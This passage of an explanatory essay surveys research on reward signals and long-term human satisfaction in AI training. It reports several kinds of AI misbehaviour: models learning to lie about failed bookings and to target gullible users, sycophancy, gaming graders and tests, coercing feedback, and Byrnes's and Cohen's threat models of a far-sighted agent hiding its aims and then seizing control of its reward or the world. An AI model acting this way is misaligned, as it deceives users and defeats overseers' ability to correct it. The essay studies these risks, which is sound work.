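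*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a later paper by Liang, Hu and colleagues in the same group, examined what the ordinary training had done to Llama-3-8B. They varied what the assistant could see about the cheapest product. When the product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the assistant claimed it was there 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the entry was blank, false assurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also estimated what the model took to be true from the probabilities of its answers to multiple-choice questions. Those estimates lost much less accuracy than its claims did. So the training mostly left the assistant's information about the products intact, but weakened the link between that information and what it told customers.

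Hibbard expected an intelligent AI to use its knowledge of consequences on people's behalf. In this experiment, the assistant had this knowledge all along, but the knowledge made no difference until the consequences affected the reward.

### Two hundred shoppers

Simulated customers might not react as people do, so Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online. Each took part in one of ten shopping scenarios and interacted with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. They could ask about the price or the required feature, and received answers the model had written in advance. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5. The researchers then told the buyers whether the product met the requirement, asked everyone for a second rating, and let buyers return their purchases.

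| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers with regrets | 0.64 | 0.23 |

At first, people liked the two assistants about equally. Their first ratings were a fair guide to how well they had done with the hindsight-trained assistant, but had no detectable relationship to how well they had done with the one trained on immediate feedback. Immediate satisfaction was a reasonable proxy only when the assistant had not learned to produce it directly.

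The later rating is "long-term" only in a loose sense. The participants were shopping for imaginary products, and half of them finished the study in under five minutes. Anyone could also check the outcome, because the researchers had fixed the requirement in advance.

In Hibbard's design, the AI uses its world model to find out what makes people happy. In *RLHS*, the world model shows consequences to a judge who already knows what the customer wants, so nobody has to discover that screen resolution matters. The experiment is good evidence that showing a judge the consequences can correct a short-sighted signal, but it is not evidence of elaboration, in which an AI would work out from smiles that friendship is important.

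Keeping a judge has one advantage over Hibbard's arrangement. A person who watches a simulation of an operation that fixes a face in a permanent smile can object to it, whereas a recogniser that scores future faces would give the result full marks. This helps only if the outcome has not changed the judge. The equations treat the preferences θ as fixed, so they do not cover an assistant that changes customers' preferences, for example by persuading them that they never needed 8K.

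Even in the shop, the judge could miss problems. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained assistant mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. The simulated outcome looked fine because the dishwasher had adjustable racks and partial hindsight doesn't include information about products the customer didn't buy. Hindsight fails in the same way when a friend lies so well that nobody finds out. The researchers also tested *oracle hindsight*, which gives the judge complete information. This brought satisfaction and utility closer together, but complete information is rarely available in real life.

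The honesty may have carried over to other tasks. Llama-3-8B, trained only on shopping, was also tested on detecting invented facts in answers to general questions. Its accuracy was 57% before training, 50% after ordinary training and 58% after training with hindsight. The gain over the original model is tiny, so hindsight mainly prevented the damage that ordinary training caused.

Later work has made simulated people more realistic and reduced the computing power they need. *CollabLLM* (2025) rewards a reply according to simulations of how the rest of the conversation might go. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), Naous, Boutilier and colleagues trained simulated users on records of real conversations to produce private thoughts and a rating along with each message. These ratings worked as well as a separate judge when used as a reward, and took less than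 half the computing power. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) presents a method that writes a description of a user, simulates a conversation from it, compares the result with what the real person said and revises the description. All of this work concerns what people do during a conversation. A simulator could reproduce that behavior accurately and still fail to predict how the person will be doing a year later.

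### Approval without a view of the consequences

Researchers have studied the opposite case, in which a system learns from approval alone, for longer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B on approval and disapproval from simulated users. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all cases. In one setting, it tried to book travel for users who could not see that the booking system had failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so within a few rounds of training the model was telling them the booking had gone through.

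In another setting, users asked a chatbot therapist to support a harmful habit. The researchers made only 2% of the users gullible enough to reward such support. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their habits, but gave everyone else sensible advice. An average rating would barely have shown the problem, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect it.

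Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful often helped, but in the booking task it changed the form of the deception. The assistant stopped lying about bookings and began to talk people out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

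One of these settings shows how hindsight can fail. Simulated users asked whether they should try something risky, such as smoking, then acted on the advice and came back to continue the conversation. The researchers had arranged for those who took the risk to enjoy it, so they gave higher ratings afterwards, and the model learned to leave out the dangers. The users had seen only the pleasant beginning of the outcome when they gave their ratings. Williams and colleagues admit that the set-up is unrealistic, but many harmful habits do begin enjoyably.

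In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

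Before release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

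This accident had several possible causes, so it cannot show how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) says that most of the evidence in the wider research is also observational, and that it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or some interaction between them is responsible. The shopping experiments are useful partly because they varied only the timing of the judge's feedback.

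### Choosing a signal because it predicts the future

Developers can also look for an immediate signal that correlates with long-term satisfaction and train on it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* with Meta's chatbot, which lets people attach a heart to a reply. They looked at which reactions on a person's first day predicted that the person would still be using the chatbot in the second week. When the share of replies with hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the same difference went with 5% higher odds.

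Researchers trained a model to predict when users would give a chatbot's reply a heart, added its score to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested the resulting chatbots on real users. With a small weight on hearts, the chatbot received 9.7% more of them. With a larger weight it received 28% more, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of its replies containing "bye" also rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said goodbye in every message.

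People tend to give a heart when a pleasant conversation ends, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received one. In training, the chatbot learned to say goodbye to get hearts. The link between hearts and staying may also be confounded, since people who enjoy the chatbot are likely both to give hearts and to stay. The live trial measured hearts, so it doesn't show whether more people returned, and a chatbot that keeps ending conversations might well drive them away.

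Recommender systems, which choose the videos or songs people are offered, have faced this problem for longer. A click is recorded at once but is weak evidence of whether the person was glad to have watched. In a 2021 post, *On YouTube's Recommendation System*, the YouTube engineering executive Cristos Goodrow described the company's solution. YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counts watch time as valuable only if the rating is four or five, and uses a model to predict everyone else's ratings.

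Some recommender systems have been trained on predicted behaviour months ahead. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (2022), Yuyan Wang and colleagues searched the records of a platform with billions of users for habits that predicted more frequent visits five months later. When they used those habits as rewards, long-term use improved in live experiments. At Spotify, Lucas Maystre, Daniel Russo and Yu Zhao reported in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) that a podcast recommender built to predict listening over months clearly did better over the long term than one built on short-term measures.

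These demonstrations, which involved real people, are the largest to show that a learned forecast can extend a quick signal over a much longer period. However, the forecasts predict only visits and listening. People return to things they value and also to things they wish they could give up, and both count as successes in a forecast of visits. These systems have a longer horizon than a system that counts clicks, but their designers still had to decide what to forecast.

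### Outcomes that people do not recognise

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, provide some evidence on whether people's own later judgement would be a better target than their visits. They searched conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed over personal decisions and moral judgements to the AI. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

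The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of these harms had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. This fits the shopping experiments, in which the assistant that did the most harm got the best reviews.

Among conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened, ratings varied with the type of harm. Some people had sent messages that Claude wrote for them, often to a partner or relative, and came back to say they regretted it, some writing "It wasn't me." These conversations received far fewer thumbs-up than average. Other people had come to believe something false, such as a conspiracy theory, with Claude's encouragement, and some had ended relationships or moved home because of it. Their conversations were rated above average, and most of them still held the belief.

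The comparison has weaknesses. Users choose what to rate, a rating applies to a whole conversation, and the researchers identified the first group partly by its expressions of regret, so its low ratings are unsurprising. But the second group poses a serious problem for any plan to learn values from later satisfaction, because these people had lived through the consequences and still approved. Even a perfect simulation of their lives, scored by how they said things had gone, would have recorded a success. The shoppers, by contrast, changed their ratings because the experimenters told them what they had really bought.

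## Correcting the reward through continuing human feedback

OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to ChatGPT within days because people noticed the problem and stepped in. Hibbard in 2004, and the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton in 2025, proposed building this kind of correction into the AI itself. Both proposals add a second layer of learning that keeps adjusting the reward as people respond to what the AI does.

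### A recogniser that keeps learning

Hibbard (2004), in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, describes a mind as a collection of learning processes, each with its own inputs, outputs and reward. Some processes earn reward for accurate predictions, and these build the world model. Two other sets of processes determine how the machine treats people:

1. One set learns to recognise humans and their happiness. Its reward is agreement from the people it currently recognises as human.
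2. The other set learns how to act in the world. Its reward is human happiness, as the first set currently recognises it.

Suppose the machine sees a woman crying at her daughter's wedding and classifies her as unhappy. The other guests tell it that she is delighted. The first set of processes loses reward for its answer and learns a better one, and the second set no longer has a reason to stop the wedding. Under Hibbard's 2001 plan, engineers would have finalised the recogniser in advance, so the machine would have kept misreading tears of joy.

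Hibbard changed his mind because he expected the world to change, especially once intelligent machines were at work. In 2005 he added that technology would bring new ways to modify people, through biology or artificial body parts. A recogniser trained on today's faces might not classify future people as happy, or might not recognise them as people at all.

In a message to Yudkowsky on 7 June 2006, Hibbard said that he now repudiated hard-wired recognition, though he was not sure it would fail. He thought a superintelligence might understand that people would be happier in other physical forms, and might then modify itself to keep recognising them. But if the plan depended on this, he reasoned, the designer might as well build in continued learning from the start. Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard was predicting what the machine would do by imagining himself in its place. That criticism seems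 right, because under a fixed recogniser people in a new form would earn the machine no reward, so it would have a reason to stop them changing.

In the same message, Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky's smiley faces were too easy a target. He asked critics to assume a superintelligence that meets six conditions:

1. It recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human does, and keeps relearning this as people change.
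2. It gives the dead the lowest possible happiness score, so that it has no motive to kill the unhappy.
3. It combines everyone's happiness in some way, such as averaging, that gives it no motive to raise or lower the population for its own sake.
4. It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness, so that it concentrates on people who need help.
5. It models every individual and what makes that individual happy in the long run.
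6. It models how people interact, and how this affects the happiness of each.

Yudkowsky dismissed the list as "Rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". Hibbard could fairly ask critics to argue against his best design, but most of the conditions describe what the finished machine can do and leave out how to train it. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone knew how to meet the first condition, so a critic who assumes it has been met gives up the main objection.

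The second and third conditions also conflict if the machine uses an average. Suppose ten living people each have a happiness of 8 and ten dead people count as 0, so the average is 4. Adding one more person at 8 raises it to about 4.2, which gives the machine a reason to create people. When that person dies, the average falls to about 3.8, which gives a far-sighted machine a reason not to create them. A machine that uses an average including the dead is therefore not neutral about population size.

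### Fake agreement and altered people

Yudkowsky thought the second layer had the same problem as the first. A machine that could fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces could also fill it with tiny speakers saying "Yes! Good job!" The speakers would confirm its definition of happiness, just as the faces had triggered the old recogniser.

Hibbard's first layer takes corrections from whoever it currently recognises as human, so mistakes about who is human can reinforce themselves. He did not say how the machine should combine people's judgements, but suppose it takes a majority vote among 1,000 people. If the recogniser mistakes a talking doll for a human, and the doll votes to count other dolls as human, the people outvote it and the recogniser learns to exclude it. But if the recogniser has accepted 1,001 such dolls, they outvote the people, and further learning makes the mistake permanent.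 The design can recover from small errors only if people correct them faster than the machine multiplies them.

Hibbard's appeal to human consensus applies here too, since a machine that had learned whom people count as human would never accept the first doll as human. On 15 June he told Yudkowsky that he thought the machine could also learn the consensus on long-term life satisfaction. But people agree much less about who is living well than about who is human. The processes that act in the world also get more reward if the standard becomes easier to meet. They could persuade people that an evening alone with a screen is as good as one with friends, and the recogniser would then learn the lower standard from real people.

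Robin Lee Powell, another member of the SL4 mailing list, raised a different objection with Hibbard on 7 June 2006, and they argued about it the next day. Powell said that an AI meeting all six conditions could switch on people's pleasure centres and leave them on. Hibbard pointed to his 2005 essay, in which he called for long-term life satisfaction over immediate pleasure. Powell answered that switching on the pleasure centres *is* long-term satisfaction, and that if it weren't, the AI could switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead.

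Hibbard replied that most people would not recognise this as life satisfaction. They see it in someone who is physically and socially active, has love and meaningful work, and enjoys intelligent conversation. He argued that the AI would share this view and would know, as Powell did, that people would not want their pleasure centres left on, so it would have no reason to leave them on. Powell said that he cared about what people say they want, whereas the AI would care only about what makes them happy. Hibbard answered that what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions, as is the whole way they live.

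This is a better reply than saying the recogniser could get better at recognising smiles. It makes the recogniser judge a whole life, so someone who sits blissfully in a chair for forty years would fail. It also gives weight to the objections people make before anyone touches their brains. If the recogniser had learned this standard perfectly and kept it, Powell's AI would gain nothing from the procedure.

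However, Hibbard ended the same reply by saying the AI should keep relearning these judgements from people, because their expressions of happiness may change. If the AI switched on everyone's pleasure centres, it would then relearn from people in that condition. They might well say they had never been more satisfied, and the recogniser would earn reward for matching their answers. A fixed recogniser would reject these lives, but it would also reject good changes that nobody had foreseen. Hibbard's design needs a way to distinguish changes people have freely chosen from changes the machine has imposed, and people's agreement afterwards cannot provide it.

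### Heart rates, exam results and user satisfaction

Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Sutton designed Dyna, a program that learns from imagined experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), written for the book *Designing an Intelligence*, they argue that AI will soon learn mostly from its own experience and much less from human-written text. Its rewards would come from *grounded signals*, measurements of what happens in the world, such as heart rate, profit, exam results or energy use. People can supply these too. Someone who has eaten a cake can report how it tasted, while an expert who has only read the recipe has to guess. *RLHS* drew much the same distinction between feedback given before and after the outcome.

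A single signal could not serve every user's purposes, so Silver and Sutton suggest a reward that adapts to each user. For someone who wants to get fitter, it would work like this:

1. The user types "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the surroundings, and turns them into one number. It might base that number on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken.
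3. The agent learns to increase the number. Its world model predicts, for example, how the user's sleep would change if it recommended a gym, and the agent corrects the model when the prediction is wrong.
4. The user says how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network from step 2.

Silver and Sutton call this *bi-level optimisation*. The upper level optimises user feedback, and the lower level optimises the grounded signals that the network has selected. They expect a small amount of human data to guide a great deal of learning. A fitness tracker that takes a reading every minute produces 10,080 readings a week, so a user could steer the agent with one rating a week, without judging each action.

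On a DeepMind podcast, Silver applied the idea to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips covers the world with them. If the system's overall goal is to support human well-being, he said, it will notice people's distress signals when it starts to make too many paperclips, and will change its combination of rewards. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that making such a system safe would take an enormous amount of research. The chapter also says that the process does not guarantee perfect alignment, and compares it to the way people revise the goals they set for each other when somebody games them.

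Silver's distress signals play the same role as the unhappy faces in Hibbard's design. But Hibbard wanted happiness to be the only reward for actions, whereas Silver and Sutton let each user choose the goal and use satisfaction to correct the reward. The chapter says little about how this correction would work. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) agrees with the chapter's general direction but objects that it never explains how the system would choose the signals or decide how much weight to give each.

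*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes the reward for YouTube's recommender. To approximate long-term satisfaction, the agent can draw on roughly 100 signals and combinations of signals, including watch time, survey answers and whether people keep using the site. It added a signal for whether the user is actively engaging, and the resulting reward clearly outperformed one that engineers had designed. The agent also tuned the reward's settings to improve results both on YouTube as a whole and on one part of it, which engineers had tried and failed to do for several months.

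This is good evidence that a machine can find a better combination of signals than people can by hand. But the agent balanced conflicting business objectives, and individual users had no direct way to correct it. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) comes slightly closer to Silver's distress signals. Its method subtracts reward for behaviour that predicts poor long-term outcomes, using a viewing-time threshold that depends on how often the person uses the service. It also rewards recommendations that lead people beyond their established interests. The method still infers all of this from behaviour, so an unhappy user who keeps watching may look satisfied.

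In robotics, *ROOT* (2026) starts from a behaviour that the user specifies. It works out which physical signals are relevant and what could go wrong, writes a program that computes the reward, and trains a robot policy on it. An AI model then watches video of the robot and gives feedback, which the system uses to revise the reward. The system records every attempt, including failures, with the change it made and the effect it expected, so that it can use the lessons in later attempts. Because the feedback comes from a model, the system can try many rewards without asking the user to judge each one. However, video is less likely to show that the user regrets asking for the behaviour than that the robot has fallen over.

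Research on changing rewards offers little general reassurance. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys methods that add extra rewards to help an agent learn. In one two-level method, the upper level adjusts the weights on these extra rewards to improve the agent's performance on the true reward, but no theorem shows that the adjustment preserves the true objective. That method also has a true reward to check against, whereas the nearest equivalent in Silver and Sutton's design is what the user says.

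### When every available reward can be gamed

Steven Byrnes criticized Silver and Sutton's proposal in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He wrote that if the reward depends on heart rate, sleep and steps, a powerful AI could force the user to exercise forever under threat of death, attach the step tracker to a paint shaker, or drug the user to increase their sleep. An AI told to help someone learn Spanish over five years could copy itself, gather money around the world and bribe whoever marks the exam.

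Human feedback does not remove the problem, because the AI can force people to give good feedback. If the reward depends on signs of happiness and distress, the AI can alter the people who show them. Yudkowsky and Powell had made much the same points to Hibbard nearly twenty years earlier.

Byrnes expected Silver and Sutton to answer that the upper level would replace a bad reward. He pictured that level as two buttons, "good" and "bad", which train a small learner to weight 100 measurements, such as the user's body mass index or a company's profits. He called the space of possible rewards "a 100-dimensional snake pit" and argued that if every setting of the weights leads to dangerous behaviour, a clever way of choosing between them doesn't help.

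An invented example with two signals shows when this is true. Each signal runs from 0 to 1, and the last three columns give the reward when steps make up 20%, 36% or 60% of the total.

| What the agent does | Steps | Sleep | Steps 20% | Steps 36% | Steps 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches the user | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Shakes the tracker | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Drugs the user | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
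| Does both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the agent can cheat in only one way at a time, coaching earns more than cheating when steps make up between a third and 40% of the reward. User feedback might move the weights into that range, because the weight on sleep falls when users complain of waking up groggy, and the weight on steps falls when they complain of finding the tracker in a paint shaker. But once the agent can cheat in both ways at once, cheating earns more at every weighting, so feedback about the weights can't help.

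More signals would make cheating harder, since the agent would have to fake each one. A neural network could also learn something more complicated than a weighted sum, including a large penalty for drugging people. Byrnes challenges readers to write down a reward for supporting human well-being and offers to explain how an AI could game it, but he has not proved that every reward such a network could learn is unsafe. He thinks there is probably a reward and training environment that would produce a compassionate AI, perhaps with a reward that gives it something like human social drives, but says nobody knows what they are.

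Silver and Sutton's proposal therefore works only if the network can produce at least one good reward and feedback leads the network to it before the agent can interfere. Byrnes's conclusion holds if there is no such reward or if the agent can interfere first.

The agent would interfere with different things depending on how the two levels fit together. If it pursues the current reward, it has a reason to stop the user changing that reward, because the change would lower the score of its present plans. Silver and Sutton note in a footnote that human feedback could instead be the agent's single overall goal. The agent would then favor changes that lead to better feedback, but it would have a reason to control the person giving it.

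Shorter-term goals would reduce both dangers. An agent rewarded for a user's fitness over the next hour has little to gain from taking control of the user's life. But it also has little incentive to protect their health next year, and Hibbard, Silver and Sutton all wanted world models for long-term planning. Byrnes thinks powerful AI will probably need long-term goals, though he regrets it.

### Correction while people can still intervene

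In public, Sutton has mostly answered such worries by questioning the fear behind them. In one talk that Byrnes quotes, he asked, "are these AIs threatening us? They don't even exist yet." At a 2023 event described in Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that agents with different goals can find common ground, as people do, and that giving advanced AI autonomy may one day be desirable. In a September 2025 speech reported in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he said that people and organisations that benefit from the fear stoke it.

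These remarks do not explain why an AI would leave the feedback alone. Byrnes points out that the chapter itself reasons confidently about machines that do not exist yet. He also notes that Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans, but often found it more profitable to take their land. Common ground is easier to find when neither side can overpower the other. In his 2005 essay, Hibbard traced the trend towards equality in human societies partly to people's roughly equal intelligence, and warned that superintelligent machines would end that equality. For this reason, he wanted democratic governments to regulate the machines' values.

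A stronger case for correction is that it already works. Developers train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they dislike the result, change the reward and try again. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, for example, an agent learned to collect points by driving in circles while its boat was on fire. Developers who see this can reward progress around the course instead. One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that Silver could accept most of the criticism and still expect people to solve the problem this way before AI can do irreversible harm.

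Byrnes agrees that this will keep working for some time. He describes a version that avoids many of the problems with immediate ratings. The AI's owner presses a reward button only after checking that a project has succeeded, for example by waiting until the money is in the bank. An undo option lets the owner reverse any training they later regret. He thinks this could produce very profitable AI, as long as the AI can learn from rare rewards and cannot seize the button.

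Byrnes does not think it would produce good research on AI safety, because the owner would have to judge whether an argument was correct, and people have believed wrong arguments about safety before. A commenter who debated this with him was more hopeful, since checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Human happiness is also harder for an owner to check than a bank balance, since many of the people whom Claude had encouraged in false beliefs still approved of the conversation after acting on it.

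Another commenter pointed out that AI researchers might also hope early training would protect people for longer. While the AI is forming its values, it cannot force anyone to give good feedback, and clumsy attempts would get bad feedback. It might therefore learn to avoid coercion and keep doing so after it becomes powerful. The commenter did not share this hope, and expected the AI's values to go astray in situations very unlike its training. Byrnes answered the argument with an example from chess. AlphaZero presumably learned early that losing its queen is bad, but it could still learn later to recognise when a queen sacrifice wins. He expects an AI capable of innovative science to reconsider its early lessons in the same way. If coercion would bring more reward, an agent that keeps learning from its reward will be under pressure to stop avoiding it.

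People may also get less warning than they expect. Byrnes worries that developers will train away early signs of deception and then congratulate themselves on solving the problem. A far-sighted agent may give no signs if it can gain more by waiting. Suppose an agent that cares only about its score gets 0.7 a week for honest work. If it took control of its feedback, it would get 1.0 a week forever, but if it tried and failed, people would switch it off and it would get nothing. Its chance of success is 75% now and will be 95% in a year.

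With a weekly discount factor of 0.95, trying now is worth 15 and waiting a year is worth about 14.3, so the agent tries now and people have a one-in-four chance of stopping it. With a discount factor of 0.999, trying now is worth 750 and waiting is worth about 937, so the agent spends the year doing honest work and its users see nothing to correct.

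## Whether the agent takes the signal as its goal or as evidence

An agent whose only goal is a high score may behave well for a year and then seize control of its feedback. But a trained agent might have a different goal, because an agent can learn from a reward without making the reward its goal.

A good world model predicts both people and rewards, so it needs some account of where rewards come from. In Hibbard's design, at least two accounts fit everything the agent has seen. Reward may depend on people's welfare, which the recogniser only measures, or it may depend on the recogniser's output, in which case welfare matters only because contented people usually smile. The agent behaves the same way under either account until it can change the output without improving anyone's life, for instance by fixing someone's face in a smile.

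### A camera and a sheet of paper

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would find out which account is right and then take control of its reward. Cohen explained their main example in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In the example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and the number is always accurate. A camera films the box, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the number as its reward.

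The box measures welfare better than any recogniser of smiles could, but the agent can still explain its past rewards in two ways. Reward equals the number on the box in what Cohen calls the *distal* model, and the number the camera sees in the *proximal* model. The two numbers have always matched, so past data fit both models. The agent could test the models by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the agent receives a reward of 1, the distal model is wrong.

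Whether this test is worthwhile depends on how heavily the agent discounts future reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest work keeps the box at 0.6. Setting up the paper loses 0.1 of reward if the distal model is right, and brings a reward of 1 from then on if the proximal model is right. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the gain is 0.4/(1 − 0.99) = 40, so the test is worthwhile if the agent's probability for the proximal model is above about 1 in 400. At γ = 0.5 the gain is only 0.8, and the probability has to exceed 1 in 9.

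People would probably notice the paper and switch the agent off. Cohen expects a far-sighted agent to foresee this and prevent anyone from interfering, which in practice means taking over the world. Even then, it could keep making its reward slightly safer, for example by building defences against comets, and it would want the energy that people need to grow food.

The argument depends on six assumptions, which are roughly these:

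1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what information is worth.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the proximal model.
4. Testing the two models costs little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out taking control of the reward, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
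6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat people at any contest that it is possible to win.

Cohen does not think these assumptions hold for every agent. The third fails for a program that has only seen chessboards, because it would need a far more complicated theory to suppose that it lives on Earth, inside a computer that scores its games. The fourth is doubtful for an agent that looks only a few steps ahead, because a test uses up much of the time it cares about. Cohen has also designed a pessimistic agent that violates the second.

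In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen argues that developers will seldom avoid the assumptions by accident, because they will want agents that plan over long periods in the real world, and because an agent that already understands cameras and computers needs little extra effort to represent the proximal model. Using deliberately optimistic figures, he gave a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent whose developers had not tried to avoid the assumptions would still violate at least one of them.

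An interviewer asked whether designers could hold up the paper themselves during training and tell the agent that this reward does not count. Cohen pointed out that they would need a signal for this, such as a button. The agent could then adopt a new proximal model, in which reward is what the camera sees unless somebody has pressed the button. Each exception makes the proximal model a little more complicated, and Cohen thought it worth investigating whether enough exceptions would lead an agent to ignore that model.

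### Whether training creates a desire for reward

The main dispute is over whether an agent that works out where reward comes from will also try to get it. Cohen reads this into the first assumption, but Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, had rejected the idea in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. He does not expect training to produce such an agent by default.

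On Turner's account, a reward strengthens whatever computations in the agent led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot was presumably attending to rubbish and bins at the time, so training makes it better at spotting rubbish and more inclined to throw it away. It may later learn about the button, but training never strengthened any thought about buttons. Similarly, nobody would expect a robot trained in a blue room to start pursuing blue walls, though it saw them before every reward. A robot that cares about clearing up rubbish could predict that pressing the button would teach it to press buttons and leave the rubbish on the floor.

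Turner disputes the usual counterargument that agents selected for high reward should end up wanting reward. He compares training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, though few people make that their aim in life. Training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward.

If Turner is right, Hibbard's critics worry too much about agents that seize the recogniser. An agent that earned smiles by looking after people might come to care about looking after people, but it might also come to care about other things that accompany smiles, such as jokes, sunshine and good manners. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent learns a goal that matches the reward in training but departs from it in new situations. Lauro Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trained an agent on a video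 game with a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran to the right-hand end anyway.

Turner added a note in 2023 that his essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust how an agent tends to act and don't use a world model. Hibbard's agent instead imagines futures and picks the one with the most predicted reward. Turner accepts that AIXI, an idealised planner that maximises reward by definition, would seize its own reward signal. A practical planner falls between model-free methods and AIXI. It has to learn to predict reward from past examples, and its predictor may have learned to track either smiling people or the recogniser's output, since both fit the examples.

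Cohen replied to Turner's view with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. The agent cannot know in advance what counts as success, so it has to watch the score, work out what raises it and do more of that. Cohen sees no difference between this and deliberately pursuing reward. He expects an agent that has found that this strategy works in games to try it elsewhere, and to find that it works there too.

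Critics reply that a player can want a high score without wanting to get it by cheating. They also compare the agent to a monk who believes a drug would feel better than any meditation but refuses it because he doesn't want to become someone who lives for the drug. The two sides disagree about what a trained agent does with new rewards. Cohen's agent keeps using them to learn what its goal is, while the monk already has a goal and uses rewards only to learn how the world works.

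### Models that follow their graders

Language models now provide some evidence on this. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do what they believe the grader rewards when their developers want something else. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would not have tested this well, because models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test and choose the answer they think the testers want.

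The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead trained two copies of a model, each on a large set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in its reinforcement learning broke the promise. Neither version had received safety training.

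| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The documents made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. The late version behaved honestly most of the time when it thought honesty would be rewarded, so it would have looked trustworthy in an ordinary test with an honest grader. In coding tests where the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers, for instance over single or double quotation marks, models also sided with the grader more as training went on. Their behaviour in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that had been trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage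 points on average, compared with 33 for the original.

OpenAI also found that o3 reasoned more explicitly about reward as this training progressed. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that modern agents often cheat on the automated tests that check their work and reason openly about fooling the grader.

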